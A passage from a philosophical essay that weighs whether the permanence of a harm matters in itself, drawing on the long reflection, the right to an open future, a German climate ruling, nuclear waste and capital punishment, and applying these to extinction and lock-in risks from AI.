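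Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, makes a related objection to the claim that preventing extinction keeps our options open because our descendants will be wiser than we are. Survival is necessary for correction but doesn't make it likely. If careful and altruistic people control the future, most terrible outcomes will already have been avoided. Gloor worries more that events will pass a point of no return before such people are in charge.

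MacAskill isn't optimistic about q either. He guesses that no one has ever come to power and then hired moral philosophers and other advisers to try to change their ideology. *The Long (Self-)Correction* lists further reasons for doubt: people are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, and often treat morality as a competition for status. In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill argues that future people are unlikely to aim successfully at the best outcomes by default. To raise q, he proposes working towards "viatopia", a state of society from which people could steer towards very good outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. It would probably have very little existential risk, many competing moral views and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. This seems the right response to the example. If q is low because of how societies make decisions, waiting won't help much unless they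 also improve how they do so.

### Moral regress

Later people could also abandon values that were right. Let k be the chance that our successors keep the right values if we hand those on, and c the chance that they correct the wrong ones if we hand those on instead. In the example,

q = 0.6k + 0.4c,

and openness is better only if 0.4c > 0.6(1 − k). The chance that we are wrong and our successors correct us has to exceed the chance that we are right and they go astray.

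| Chance of keeping right values (k) | Chance of correcting wrong values (c) | q | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.69 | Keep open |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 | Fix |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.62 | Keep open |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.54 | Fix |

Humility about our values makes the test easier to pass. If k is 0.7 and our credence in our values is 0.6, c has to exceed 0.45. If our credence falls to 0.3, c only has to exceed about 0.13. But if our successors never corrected anything, openness could not be the better policy, however unsure we were.

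Dwarkesh Patel raises this problem in his interview with MacAskill, *Will MacAskill*. He suggests that if moral change is a random walk and we have been lucky so far, a thousand years of reflection might only bring us back to the average. MacAskill replies that moral change is not wholly random, because good arguments have some influence on what people believe, though he admits that the influence is weak. The long reflection is supposed to give good arguments time to work while protecting them from stronger forces such as war and the struggle for power. This explains why reflection might need special conditions, but we have no example of a society that met them, so we can't tell whether they would be enough.

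Hanson sees a different danger, according to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024. The world has far fewer separate cultures than it had a few centuries ago, and less famine and war, so competition between cultures does less to weed out harmful changes in values. But this competition selects for survival and growth, and slaveholding empires survived and grew for a very long time. Cultural drift makes moral regress more likely only if the values that help a culture survive also tend to be right.

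### Hanson's objection to the long reflection

Hanson objects to the long reflection mostly because of what it would take to carry it out. Many small choices, each harmless, can add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People would grow used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the arrangement required a broad consensus, a small group could keep it in place forever, and the long reflection would itself become a permanent mistake.

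Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, adds that humanity might have to make irreversible political choices before the long reflection could begin. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war, for example, might require a world government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But whether to create such an order is the kind of question people were supposed to leave until after the reflection. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* doubts that a static society would be good at moral philosophy. Its members might lose the habits of logical thought that engineering encourages, and bad ideas would face less competition.

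These are serious objections to stopping nearly all change for centuries. Defenders can reply that the long reflection only needs to rule out a few very large steps, such as giving one group permanent control, while ordinary life keeps changing. That would require much less coordination, although many expensive and hard-to-reverse changes would still happen. Even this smaller version carries some risk. If there were a 10% chance that the institutions protecting openness would become a permanent and worthless regime, openness in the example would be worth 90q, and q would have to be above about 0.67.

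### If there are no moral facts to find

MacAskill says that people who reject moral realism, the view that some things are right or valuable whatever anyone thinks, can usually translate the argument into their own terms, even though talk of finding our errors seems to assume realism. Instead of the correct moral view, they can speak of the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. Our present values could then still be mistaken by our own standards, because we might give them up if we knew more or thought harder.

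However, our successors will do the reflecting, and they may start from different values. If they reach a conclusion we would never have reached, they have replaced our values without correcting them. An anti-realist who wants the future to follow their own ideals should count that as a failure, and so assign a lower q. How much lower depends on whether people who think long and carefully tend to agree. MacAskill hopes they would, and says that if they didn't, he would become more suspicious of the idea that there is a fact of the matter.

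Other anti-realists may want later people to live by whatever values those people would endorse after reflection. They can give q a much higher value, since our successors no longer have to agree with us. But their reason for openness is then closer to Spiekermann's worry about taking away options that other people might want, and no longer depends on the possibility that we are wrong.

### Gains worth fixing

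Some moral gains, such as the ban on slavery, seem too important to leave open to revision. MacAskill himself names abolition, feminism, liberalism and democracy as huge gains that we could have lost. If we are 99.9% sure that slavery is wrong, a permanent ban is worth 99.9 on the scale used above, and leaving the matter open is better only if our successors are even less likely to get it wrong than we are. It would be rash to rely on that, given how common slavery has been, so moral uncertainty is not a reason to keep every moral question open.

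Confidence alone is a poor test of what to make permanent, though, because defenders of slavery were confident too. MacAskill remarks to Patel that if the Nazis had won the war, people today would be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. A better reason to make the ban on slavery permanent is that it helps people correct other mistakes. Slavery silences the people with the strongest grounds for complaint, and according to Brown, even the British abolitionists never really asked enslaved people what they wanted for themselves. A permanent ban would keep more people able to say when something has gone wrong. The same reasoning supports permanently protecting free speech and peaceful opposition, but not making a whole way of life permanent.

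Even then, it may be wise to make only a minimum permanent. MacAskill thinks future digital beings will probably be sentient and have moral status, while people today treat AI models as property. A permanent ban on owning human beings would let later people extend the protection to other beings, but a permanent rule that only human beings can be wronged by ownership would prevent them from doing so.

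### Extra weight or a better estimate

MacAskill recommends handling moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts, by calculating an act's expected value across moral views as well as outcomes. If we do this, our estimate of expected harm already accounts for the possibility of moral error, so we don't have to add anything further for it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the government has overlooked something morally important, and that the harm in the two gambles is therefore ten times as bad as it believes. If so, people will discover the error ten years after the harm begins. In the correctable gamble, they then end the harm at once, and its true total is 10,000 units. In the permanent gamble, they can do nothing, and the true total is 50,000 units.

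| | Correctable gamble | Permanent gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm if the government is right (90%) | 5,000 units | 5,000 units |
| Total harm if it is wrong (10%) | 10,000 units | 50,000 units |
| Average total | 5,500 units | 9,500 units |
| Expected harm, at a 1% chance of occurring | 55 units | 95 units |

The permanent gamble is now much worse, though the two looked equal by the government's own values. But the whole difference is in expected harm. If the permanent harm were about 2.9 units a year instead of 5, the gambles would be equal again, and the chance of moral error would give no further reason to prefer the correctable one. This fits how the argument's defenders describe it. Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, calls the reason for keeping options open prudential and lists it separately from any duties to future generations. Westeren likewise says that, on his account,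 options matter because of what people may be able to do with them, not for their own sake.

Different moral views may not share a scale for comparing what is at stake. If killing one person would save five, then on some views refusing would lose four lives on balance, while on others killing would be a terrible wrong. MacAskill acknowledges that it is hard to say which side has more at stake. If there is no answer, we can't fully calculate expected harm across moral views, though it may still be sensible to leave the decision to better-informed people. But this reason for leaving it to them applies only because we can't complete the calculation, and it doesn't show how much we should give up to keep correction possible.

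Moral uncertainty can still give irreversibility extra weight, but only by drawing on other arguments that it is a distinct wrong. On MacAskill's approach, someone who gives 20% credence to the view that permanence itself wrongs later people should give that wrong a fifth of its full weight, provided they can compare it with other harms. Whether permanence does wrong them depends on arguments that don't start from our fallibility, such as the claim that later people are entitled to choose for themselves even if they would choose no better than we would.

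## The right of later generations to an open future

Adults are entitled to choose their own religion, work and spouse, even if someone wiser would choose better for them. If later generations have a similar claim over their own affairs, permanently making a decision for them may wrong them even if the decision was good. They could have this complaint without being worse off than if they had decided for themselves, so a decision's permanence might count against it in addition to any harm it does.

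The American philosopher Joel Feinberg introduced the "right to an open future" in a 1980 essay about children. He argued that children have a right not to have others close off choices that will be theirs to make as adults.

### Rights held in trust for children

Millum explains in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* that Feinberg sorted rights by who can hold them. Adults and children share some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted. Only adults have the right to practise a religion of their choice, because a baby cannot choose one. Children also have rights of their own. Some of these, such as the right to food, come from their dependence on adults. The others are "rights-in-trust", which are adult rights of choice that parents and others must save until the child can exercise them.

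Someone can violate a child's right-in-trust long before the child can use it. In Feinberg's example, anyone who cut off the legs of a two-month-old baby, who can't yet walk, would already violate the baby's right to walk freely down the pavement. The example works because the damage is permanent, whereas a parent who keeps a toddler indoors for a week restricts the child but takes nothing from the future adult.

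Millum distinguishes three readings of the right. The weak reading requires others to let the child develop the capacity to make choices, which hardly anyone disputes. The moderate reading also requires that the child grow up with a reasonable range of skills and options. The strong reading requires that the child reach adulthood with as many options as possible. Feinberg's wording is ambiguous, but his method seems to lead to the strong reading, because it protects in advance whatever a person would need to exercise each adult right and gives no reason to protect some options and not others.

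The strong reading has implausible results. In one of Millum's cases, a popular sect admits only people baptised as infants, and its leader offers to baptise Graeme's baby daughter at home for free. Graeme refuses, so she can never join. In another, Shamina takes an attractive job in a new city, where her son's school is adequate but has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language than his old one. Both parents have closed off options for their children, but it is hard to believe that either has violated a child's rights. No upbringing could keep every option open anyway. If a rival sect admitted only people who had never been baptised, Graeme would have to close off one sect or the other.

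Millum also challenges the inference that a child's later rights give us duties now. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. A baby has not decided anything, so there is no decision to respect.

This second objection seems weaker when the interference is permanent. Someone who permanently removes an option today also blocks the adult who tries to take it in thirty years' time, and that adult will have made a decision. But the adult can complain only if they were entitled to the option. We therefore need to know which options people are entitled to, and Millum thinks we cannot work this out from the right to an open future. In *No right to an open future*, Millum (2025) concludes that there is no compelling argument for a distinctive right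 of this kind, and that any justified claims made in its name rest on children's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights.

### Extending the right to generations

Several years before the essay on children, Feinberg (1974) defended the rights of future people in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*. Feinberg points out that we don't know who will be alive in five hundred years, but we know they will need living space, fertile soil and fresh air. He compares them to shadowy human figures in the distance and says we must not throw bombs at such figures, even though we can't tell who or how many they are.

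Westeren argues that future people have rights to autonomy as well as to survival. An autonomous person is at least part author of their own life. Other people can interfere with this by stopping someone from pursuing their idea of a good life, or by improperly shaping that idea in the first place. From these two kinds of interference he derives five dimensions for judging what we do to later generations:

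- **Basic needs.** Later people must have what they need to survive, such as clean water and a habitable environment.
- **Sufficient options.** They must be able to make meaningful choices. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a man stuck in a pit for life with enough to eat, who can decide when to sleep and which ear to scratch but little else. His basic needs are met, but he is not autonomous.
- **Diversity.** People will disagree about what makes a good life, so the options must suit more than the most popular view.
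- **Indeterminacy.** We should not deliberately try to fix what later people will value.
- **Minimal direction.** When we decide what to preserve for them, we should steer them towards our own values as little as possible.

The first three protect people's ability to live by their values, and the last two protect their ability to form them. Without the last two, we could leave our successors very little and make sure they were content with it.

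This version of the right is moderate and has an independent account of which options matter, so it answers part of Millum's criticism. But Millum would probably object to the last two dimensions. Changing an adult's mind with good arguments doesn't violate the adult's rights, so a right held in trust for a child can't forbid every attempt to shape the child's values. Westeren similarly concedes that we may build the society we think just, although this will influence what our successors believe, and that we can leave them the means to reverse our choices, such as robust democratic institutions and a civil society where unpopular ways of life survive. So the right allows us to influence later people, and gives them a complaint mainly when we leave them no way to throw off that influence.

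The non-identity problem seems to undermine such complaints, because most future people would never have existed if we had acted differently. Westeren replies by attaching rights to roles instead of to particular people. Somebody will live in a certain place in 2300 and will want to run their own life. That person can't say that we made them worse off, but they can say that we knew someone like them would exist and failed to act on that knowledge. Until that person exists, people alive today hold the right in trust. Trustees preserve rights without exercising them, so they should give priority to postponing irreversible commitments.

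*Irreversible Choices and Future Generations' Rights* (Palombella, 2023) replies instead that a right protects a specific interest, not a person's wellbeing as a whole, so we can violate it even if the victim's life is still worth living. Palombella also defends a narrower right than Westeren's, a right to the basic conditions of survival and dignity, which global warming or nuclear war could irreversibly destroy. Each generation may decide its own present but not other people's future. Because this right is so narrow, it needs no list of the options that make life good, but it also would not protect a well-fed population under a permanent dictatorship unless dignity includes political freedom.

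Both views need an account of how much present people must give up. Westeren first considers David Wiggins's principle that nobody should risk what is necessary to human life in the hope of gaining something superfluous. This could require everyone to live like the man in the pit so that all later people have enough to eat. A rule of always helping the generation with the least autonomy has a similar problem, because there may be a distant generation we could help only by giving up all our own autonomy. Westeren's final principle is therefore that we should give the generation with the least autonomy as much as possible, unless the present generation would have to give up too much of its own.

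The present generation decides how much is too much. This is a weakness, since it lets a trustee with a personal stake in the property decide how much of it to keep. Westeren suggests that people appointed to represent future generations should have more than advisory powers. That would help, but present people would still choose the representatives.

### The democratic version

Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation could rightfully bind the next. As Palombella recounts, Jefferson held that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a legal right to use something without using it up. For example, a tenant for life may pick the apples but not cut down the orchard. Jefferson also objected to long-term public debt, since making people repay money borrowed before they were born is a kind of taxation without representation.

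In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Jefferson calculated that a generation lasts about nineteen years and proposed that every law should lapse after that time. He argued that giving the next generation the power to repeal laws was not enough, because factions, corruption and unequal representation make repeal difficult in practice. Madison objected that expiring laws would cause instability, and that some debts, such as those from a war of independence, pay for things that later people enjoy. These objections are a good reason not to let every law lapse, but Jefferson was right that people can have the legal power to change something and still be unable to change it.

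Thompson (2010) takes a more moderate view in *Representing Future Generations*, arguing that democracies neglect the future partly because people prefer immediate benefits and partly because politicians want results before they leave office. Giving more people the vote doesn't help those who are not yet alive. They can try to change our laws later, but by then the damage may be irreversible. Thompson includes political damage, because democracy depends on informal habits and public confidence that may be impossible to restore once lost.

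Thompson therefore proposes that citizens act as trustees of the democratic process. We know little about what later people will want, but whatever it is, they will need some way to make decisions together. The less demanding form of this principle requires us to leave our successors at least as much capacity for collective decisions as we have. He adapts this from John Locke's rule that people may take land as their own if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. A more demanding form would require us to increase our successors' control as far as possible without reducing our own.

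Trustees of this kind don't have to keep every law easy to change. Thompson accepts constraints on later majorities if they help people reach settled and informed decisions, such as rules that protect elections from a temporary majority. His proposal also requires less foresight than Westeren's, because we only have to make sure that later generations can decide, not guess whether they will prefer cliffs or steppes.

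In the early 1980s, the German sociologist Claus Offe, writing about disputes over nuclear power and nuclear missiles, argued that permanent decisions are a problem for democracy even among people now alive. A minority has good reason to obey a law it opposes if it can hope to become the majority and revise the law, but an irreversible decision removes that hope. On this argument, majority rule depends on later majorities being able to revise decisions, so a majority's authority is weakest over decisions that nobody can undo.

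This doesn't require the majority to be wrong or the result to be harmful. But taken strictly, Offe's condition would deny majorities the authority to build a large dam or fight a war. It is more plausible if limited to decisions that would remove later people's ability to govern themselves, or that would affect nearly everything else they might decide. A permanent transfer of political power to AI systems would do both. A private company that risked such a transfer would not have even the authority of a majority.

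### Freedom over time in German climate law

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used a similar idea in an order of 24 March 2021. The complainants, several of them young, challenged the country's 2019 climate law. It required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 55% from their 1990 level by 2030, but lacked enough detail about what would happen afterwards.

The court began from the fact that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that people cannot currently undo most of the warming it causes. To keep warming below any given limit, Germany can therefore emit only a certain total amount. The government's environmental advisers had estimated this total at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards, and the law allowed the country to use most of it by 2030. After that, the state would have to cut emissions very sharply. Since almost everything people do still causes emissions, directly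 or indirectly, such cuts could severely restrict nearly every freedom the constitution protects.

The court held that the law already affected the complainants' freedom, even though the restrictions lay years ahead. It called this an advance effect resembling an interference with their rights. This is close to Feinberg's point about the baby's legs, because the state could violate a freedom before anyone could use it. The court ordered the legislature to plan the reductions after 2030 in more detail. Within months, Germany raised its 2030 reduction target to 65% and moved its date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

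The judges required the state to share a limited freedom more fairly between earlier and later years. They didn't forbid irreversible emissions, or even find the 2030 target itself unconstitutional. One can defend this requirement as fair distribution without giving permanence any extra weight, although the problem arises only because later people can't restore what earlier people have used.

The court also said that people not yet born cannot at present hold fundamental rights under the constitution, although the state has a duty to protect future generations. The complainants relied on their own rights, because many of them would be alive to experience the restrictions.

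### Nuclear waste and the burden of keeping a choice open

Spent nuclear fuel remains dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Most specialists favour burying it deep underground, but they have long disagreed about whether later people should be able to get it back.

If buried nuclear waste is retrievable, later people can repair a leaking container, adopt a better method of disposal or use the remaining fuel. But someone must then maintain the tunnels, guard the material and remember how the repository works. Each generation must also pass the necessary money and skills to the next, and a war or economic collapse could interrupt this work. Sealing the repository frees later people from these tasks but makes mistakes much harder to correct.

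In the 1980s, a Swedish government advisory body proposed that a nuclear waste repository should make later checks and repairs unnecessary without making them impossible. Several countries have since sought a similar compromise. A 2006 French law requires deep disposal to be reversible for at least a hundred years. Germany's 2017 rules require the waste to be retrievable while the repository operates and recoverable for 500 years after it closes. These periods are very short compared with how long the waste stays dangerous.

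Westeren's dimensions don't settle the choice between the two policies, because both affect later people's autonomy. Keeping the waste retrievable gives later people one more option, but they must spend resources on it that could have given them others. They also inherit a duty of care they never agreed to. The Swedish proposal seems the best answer, since it lets later people intervene without forcing them to. But it depends on sealing the waste so that it stays safe even if nobody ever checks it again.

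A similar burden would arise with AI. Suppose people let AI systems run electricity grids and hospitals, but can legally switch the systems off at any time. Switching them off is a real option only if enough people still know how to run the grids and hospitals themselves. Each generation would have to keep training people in skills that it hardly ever used, and might understandably decide to stop.

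### If there are no later generations

Extinction raises a much harder problem. A right to an open future belongs to people who will one day want to make choices, but if humanity dies out, no such people will exist to find their options closed.

Feinberg argues that future people's rights depend on their coming into existence. They have interests that will need protection if they ever live, but no interest in coming into existence, and so no right to it. He imagines that everyone alive joins an ascetic religion and freely agrees to have no more children, so the species dies out within a few decades. Feinberg calls this a "deeply moving tragedy" but concludes that it "would violate no one's rights".

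Others who defend the rights of future people mostly agree that nobody has a right to exist. Critics had objected that if future people had any rights against us, they would also have a right to exist, which seems absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intergenerational justice replies that people can have rights if they come to exist, even though they have no right to come to exist. This makes it easier to defend future people's rights against pollution or tyranny, but it also means that none of those rights protects them from never existing.

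Palombella's narrower right doesn't avoid the difficulty, although it is meant to cover the gravest threats. It protects people who would be born into unbearable conditions, so it applies to a nuclear war that leaves descendants but not to one that leaves none. Westeren takes the size of future populations as given, and Thompson assumes that there will be future citizens.

Unlike Feinberg's case, an AI catastrophe would kill people without their consent. It would violate their right to life and, for the children among them, every right held in trust. These wrongs are enormous, but they don't depend on extinction being permanent. A disaster that killed almost as many people and left a few thousand survivors to rebuild would violate almost as many rights. The survivors' descendants might even have complaints that nobody would have after extinction.

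The argument therefore fits lock-in much better than extinction. Under a permanent dictatorship, every generation includes people who want to govern themselves and can't. But if a developer must choose between an AI system with a 1% risk of permanent tyranny and one with a 1% risk of extinction, the right to an open future counts only against the first, which is an awkward result. Defenders can reply that the right is one reason among several, and that expected harm may count much more heavily against extinction. This is a fair reply, but the right still can't explain why extinction's permanence should matter in itself.

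### Claims of people already alive

One way around the problem is to show that we owe a continuing human future to people alive today. Gheaus (2016), in *The Right to Parent and Duties Concerning Future Generations*, starts from the claim that every child has a right to adequate life prospects. For anyone who could become a good enough parent, these prospects include the chance to raise children. To raise children justly, parents must be able to give them adequate prospects too, including the chance to raise children of their own, and the same is true for every later generation. Adults today therefore owe it to children now alive to leave a world that can support adequate lives indefinitely.

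We owe this duty to children who already exist, though it concerns all later generations. A generation would therefore violate it by using up so many resources that humanity dies out after its grandchildren. The people left with too little would have to give up parenthood or have children they couldn't provide for, and Gheaus argues that forcing this choice on anyone is unjust when we could reasonably have avoided it.

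This works well for slow exhaustion but less well for sudden extinction. If an AI system killed everyone without warning in three hundred years, no parent would have faced that choice. The last children would not have had adequate prospects, so the chain of duties might still cover them. But the same would apply to children who died in a disaster that left survivors. The argument gives people alive now a claim against the deaths of later children, but it does not clearly add anything for the fact that nobody would come after them.

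Someone could also appeal to young people's own lives, as the complainants in Germany did. A child of five today could be alive in 2100 and has a strong claim against anyone who risks a catastrophe before then. That claim is enough to condemn much of the risk from AI if the dangerous period is likely to come soon, but it gives no reason to worry more about the end of humanity than about the end of everyone now living.

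Kwan (2025), in *Ecological Sustainability*, argues instead that a people, understood as a group that lasts for many generations, owes it to itself to live sustainably, because this is a precondition of governing itself. The group keeps its identity whoever its later members are, which avoids the non-identity problem. It also exists now, so it would be a victim of extinction.

Westeren doubts we can rely on such collective rights. It is unclear whether anyone can wrongly violate their own rights, and stopping them from doing so looks like paternalism. This objection is weaker if a company or a small group of officials imposes the risk on everyone else, as could happen with AI, than if a whole people chooses it for itself. Even then, a defender of collective rights has to show that ending a people is a wrong beyond the wrongs to its members, and many philosophers who think only individuals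 matter morally would deny this.

### Duties without right-holders

We may also have duties to preserve humanity that don't correspond to anyone's right to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal that we owe such a duty to past and present people, though future people would benefit from it. Earlier people left us valuable goods and practices, and people alive today have projects, such as scientific research, that make sense only if others continue them. On this proposal, respect for both obliges us not to wilfully destroy the conditions they depend on.

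This gives a reason against extinction that doesn't depend on there being later people who could complain. However, someone who takes a 1% risk for some benefit isn't wilfully destroying anything, so the obligation would have to cover serious risks as well. The reason also concerns respect for what people have built and hoped for rather than later people's freedom to choose, so a permanent dictatorship that maintained the laboratories and museums might satisfy much of the obligation.

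The same entry describes two ways the prospect of extinction could harm people long before it happened. Samuel Scheffler suggests that much of what we value would lose its point if we knew that nobody would live after us. For example, someone might see little reason to work on a cancer cure that would take fifty years to develop. Catriona McKinnon argues that even if extinction never comes, people who create a mechanism that could cause it undermine human security, because they threaten what people need for valuable lives.

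These may be real harms, and McKinnon's has the advantage of not depending on the catastrophe happening. But if they are harms to people now alive, a complete calculation of expected harm should already include them. A developer that secretly ran a 1% risk of extinction would also cause little of the harm Scheffler describes, because people who didn't know about the risk wouldn't lose heart. So these accounts show that extinction risks may be worse than they first appear, but not that permanence has extra weight.

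### What the right adds to the two gambles

On this view, the permanent gamble is worse than the correctable gamble only if its harm takes away a decision that later people are entitled to make. Suppose the five units a year come from a slight, lasting fall in soil fertility, and people still govern themselves and have many ways of life open to them. They might reasonably resent the loss, but they would have no stronger complaint than Shamina's son. If the harm comes instead from a regime that nobody can remove, about forty successive generations would lose control of their own affairs.

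Severity matters too. The correctable gamble causes twenty times as much harm per year, and people could spend fifty years with no more freedom than the man in the pit. Westeren thinks it is much worse to condemn someone to a life without autonomy than to reduce the options of someone who has plenty. A brutal fifty-year dictatorship might therefore violate more important rights than a mild restriction that lasts a thousand years. The units of harm already account for this difference in severity.

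The right also cannot forbid every chance of a violation. As Westeren points out, we allow people to drive although we know that some will die as a result. The government therefore has to weigh a 1% chance of violating the right against other things. If it treats a violation as equivalent to 1,000 units of harm, the permanent gamble counts as 50 + 0.01 × 1,000, or 60. It should then prefer a correctable gamble with an expected harm of up to 60. The idea of a right doesn't determine whether the number should be 1,000, 10 or 100,000, and some defenders of rights would refuse to put any number on it.

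Preserving later people's authority over their own lives could justify accepting an expected harm of 51 instead of 50. But those people might not think it is worth the additional harm. An adult can waive a right in return for something better, while trustees have to guess whether future people would do the same. If the additional harm consisted of painful diseases, and the authority concerned a matter that few people cared about, a good trustee would probably choose less disease. Control over who governs is different, because people without it can't easily protect anything else they care about.

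If the permanent harm were extinction, the extra ten units would disappear, because there would be no later generations whose choices the government had taken away. The government would again be comparing 50 with 50, apart from anything it owed to people already alive.

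## The loss of any chance of redress

Someone who wrongs another person usually owes them redress, such as an apology, a payment or the return of their property. If a permanent harm makes redress impossible, its victims may have a further complaint besides the harm itself, because nobody can ever give them what they are owed. This complaint might also cover extinction, which the right to an open future does not cover.

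### Compensation as a condition of taking risks

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick describes a person's rights as a boundary that others normally need consent to cross. Sometimes they can't ask for consent. For example, a driver can't know in advance whom they might hit. Nozick therefore considers whether people may cross a boundary without consent if they compensate the victim afterwards. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if nobody had crossed. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, interprets Nozick as holding that, in some circumstances, a crossing followed by such compensation doesn't violate the victim's rights.

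On this account, compensation can reduce an act's harm and also make the act permissible. If nobody could compensate for the injury an act causes, nobody could meet the condition for permitting the act, and it would "in effect" be forbidden.

Taken strictly, this would forbid everything that might kill someone, including running trains. Nozick doesn't go that far, but admits believers in natural rights have no principled way to say how small a risk has to be before it is permissible. For risks of death, he suggests the next best thing might be to pay everyone exposed, whether or not they die. Payments to victims' estates could achieve something similar, because people could sell their right to the payment while alive and spend the money.

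That market would collapse if the risk were extinction, because nobody would buy a claim that falls due only when no one is left to pay or collect. A developer could still pay everyone now alive for being put at risk. It would have to set up a fund for later generations, and a regime that had seized permanent power could take the money.

Nozick also discusses Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, since each gains the freedom to pursue their own ends. This may explain why we can drive without paying every pedestrian. But Nozick points out that children who die from such risks never get a comparable benefit. Later generations similarly bear our risks but can't impose any on us. Nozick's definition of compensation also faces the non-identity problem, so most future people have a claim only under something like the threshold conception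 of harm.

### Compensating the dead

The most developed debate about errors that nobody can put right concerns capital punishment. Opponents argue that a state can release and compensate someone it has wrongly imprisoned, but can do nothing for someone it has wrongly executed.

Davis (1984), in *Is the Death Penalty Irrevocable?*, replies that the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Davis calls a punishment absolutely revocable if the state can return the person to exactly their earlier condition. Prison isn't absolutely revocable either, because nobody can give back ten lost years. A punishment is substantially revocable if the state can make up for it. Davis thinks the state has done this if it does everything in its power, provided that what it can do is far from negligible, or if it does enough that the victim would say it was worth it.

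Davis argues that a state can meet this standard even for the dead, because some of a person's interests outlive them. Yost (2011), in *The Irrevocability of Capital Punishment*, gives an example. A single father with an incurable disease works two factory jobs, and his one aim in life is to give his daughter a better future. The state executes him for a murder he didn't commit, later discovers the mistake, clears his name and pays his daughter a million dollars. He could never have done so much for her himself, and he might well have thought the exchange worth it.

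Feinberg called these "surviving interests". It is puzzling how a payment made today could benefit a man who no longer exists, since that seems to require changing the past. George Pitcher answers that later events can make things true of people while they were alive. For example, if the world ended under the next president, it would be true today that the current president is the second to last. Critics reply that something benefits or harms a person only if it changes their body or mind. Yost regards the question as open. Sunstein (2018) mentions in passing, in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, that outsiders may never know whether a remedy is enough. This is a practical difficulty here because nobody can ask the father.

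Davis does accept a difference of degree, because execution leaves less time to discover a mistake and the state can do less to make up for it. He would therefore replace the usual argument with the weaker principle that, other things equal, fallible beings should not use a penalty that makes them less likely to correct their errors.

### Yost's principle of remedy

Yost grants that a state can compensate the dead but denies that this is enough. A state could pay an innocent prisoner generously and still keep her in her cell. To undo a wrongful punishment, the state must also give the person back control over their life, meaning the ability to act on their own aims. It can do this for a prisoner but not for someone it has executed.

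Yost's essay *The Impermissibility of Execution* (2023) defends a "principle of remedy", which requires legal institutions to fix their mistakes. A liberal state commits itself to not coercing people unjustly, and Yost argues that this commitment is meaningless if the state doesn't try to put things right after breaking it. A review of his 2019 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his shorter version of the principle: "get it right or fix your mistake".

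The principle doesn't rule out execution by itself, because some murderers might deserve to die. Yost adds that courts can't reliably tell which of their verdicts are free from error. Since 1989, DNA evidence has cleared 375 wrongly convicted people in the United States, 21 of whom had been on death row. A court that is unsure should risk punishing too little rather than too much. But courts are always somewhat unsure, so this rule alone would reduce every sentence towards nothing. The possibility of remedy prevents this. A court may send someone to prison for ten years partly because it can release and compensate them if it turns out to be wrong, which it can't do after an execution.

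Some prisoners die of natural causes before anyone discovers that they were innocent. Yost accepts that their punishment, too, can no longer be remedied, but only in a weak sense, because imprisonment did not by its nature prevent a remedy.

### The objection from euthanasia

Sudarshan (2021), in *The Irrevocability of Capital Punishment and Active Voluntary Euthanasia*, argues that anyone who opposes execution because we should never risk doing an irrevocable wrong must also oppose euthanasia for patients who ask to die. Euthanasia kills the patient, so nobody could compensate them for a mistake. Doctors could make one by failing to realise that a patient is mentally ill or that relatives have made them feel like a burden. Yet Belgium, Canada and the Netherlands have abolished the death penalty and permit euthanasia. Sudarshan doesn't say which position these countries should give up, only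 that the argument applies to both practices or neither.

Sudarshan argues that Yost's principle applies to euthanasia as well as to courts, because public bodies regulate euthanasia and the argument applies to whoever carries out the killing. This is a reply to the objection that euthanasia is a private matter.

A better reply is that refusing euthanasia can also be a mistake that nobody can put right. If doctors wrongly turn a patient away, she may spend her last months in agony, and they can't compensate her afterwards. A court that chooses prison over execution can still correct a mistake, but doctors have no equally safe choice. This reply defends euthanasia but weakens the principle, which no longer forbids every risk of irrevocable wrong and instead requires us to compare the possible mistakes on each side.

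### Redress after an AI catastrophe

Suppose a company releases an AI system that causes a catastrophe. The victims can get redress only if someone owes it, someone can receive it, and an institution can enforce it.

| | Disaster with recovery | Extinction | Permanent rule by a few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes redress? | The company, and perhaps the state that let it go ahead | Nobody is left | The rulers, and the company if it still exists |
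| Who could receive it? | Survivors, and perhaps the dead through their surviving interests | Nobody is left | Every generation of subjects |
| Who could enforce it? | Courts and governments | Nobody is left | Only courts that the rulers control |
| Could victims regain control of their lives? | Survivors could | No | No |

Extinction removes all the parties at once, but what this adds to the deaths depends on whether Davis or Yost is right. On Yost's view, people killed in a catastrophe are beyond remedy whether or not anyone else survives, because each death is permanent, so the end of humanity adds little to the lack of remedy.

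On Davis's view, survivors could still do something for the dead by raising their children, finishing their work and honouring their names. Extinction would end this, because the children would be dead too, along with everyone who might have helped them. Some wishes of the dead might still come true by accident, such as a naturalist's wish for the forests to recover, but nobody would be making anything up to the naturalist. So Davis's view, which he used to deny that execution is irrevocable, gives the better reason to think that extinction's permanence matters in itself. That reason depends on the disputed claim that the dead can benefit.

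Yost's view fits permanent rule by a small group much better. A rich regime could pay its subjects generously, apologise for how it took control and still refuse to give up power. Its subjects would be like the prisoner who receives her cheque while still in her cell.

### From courts to developers

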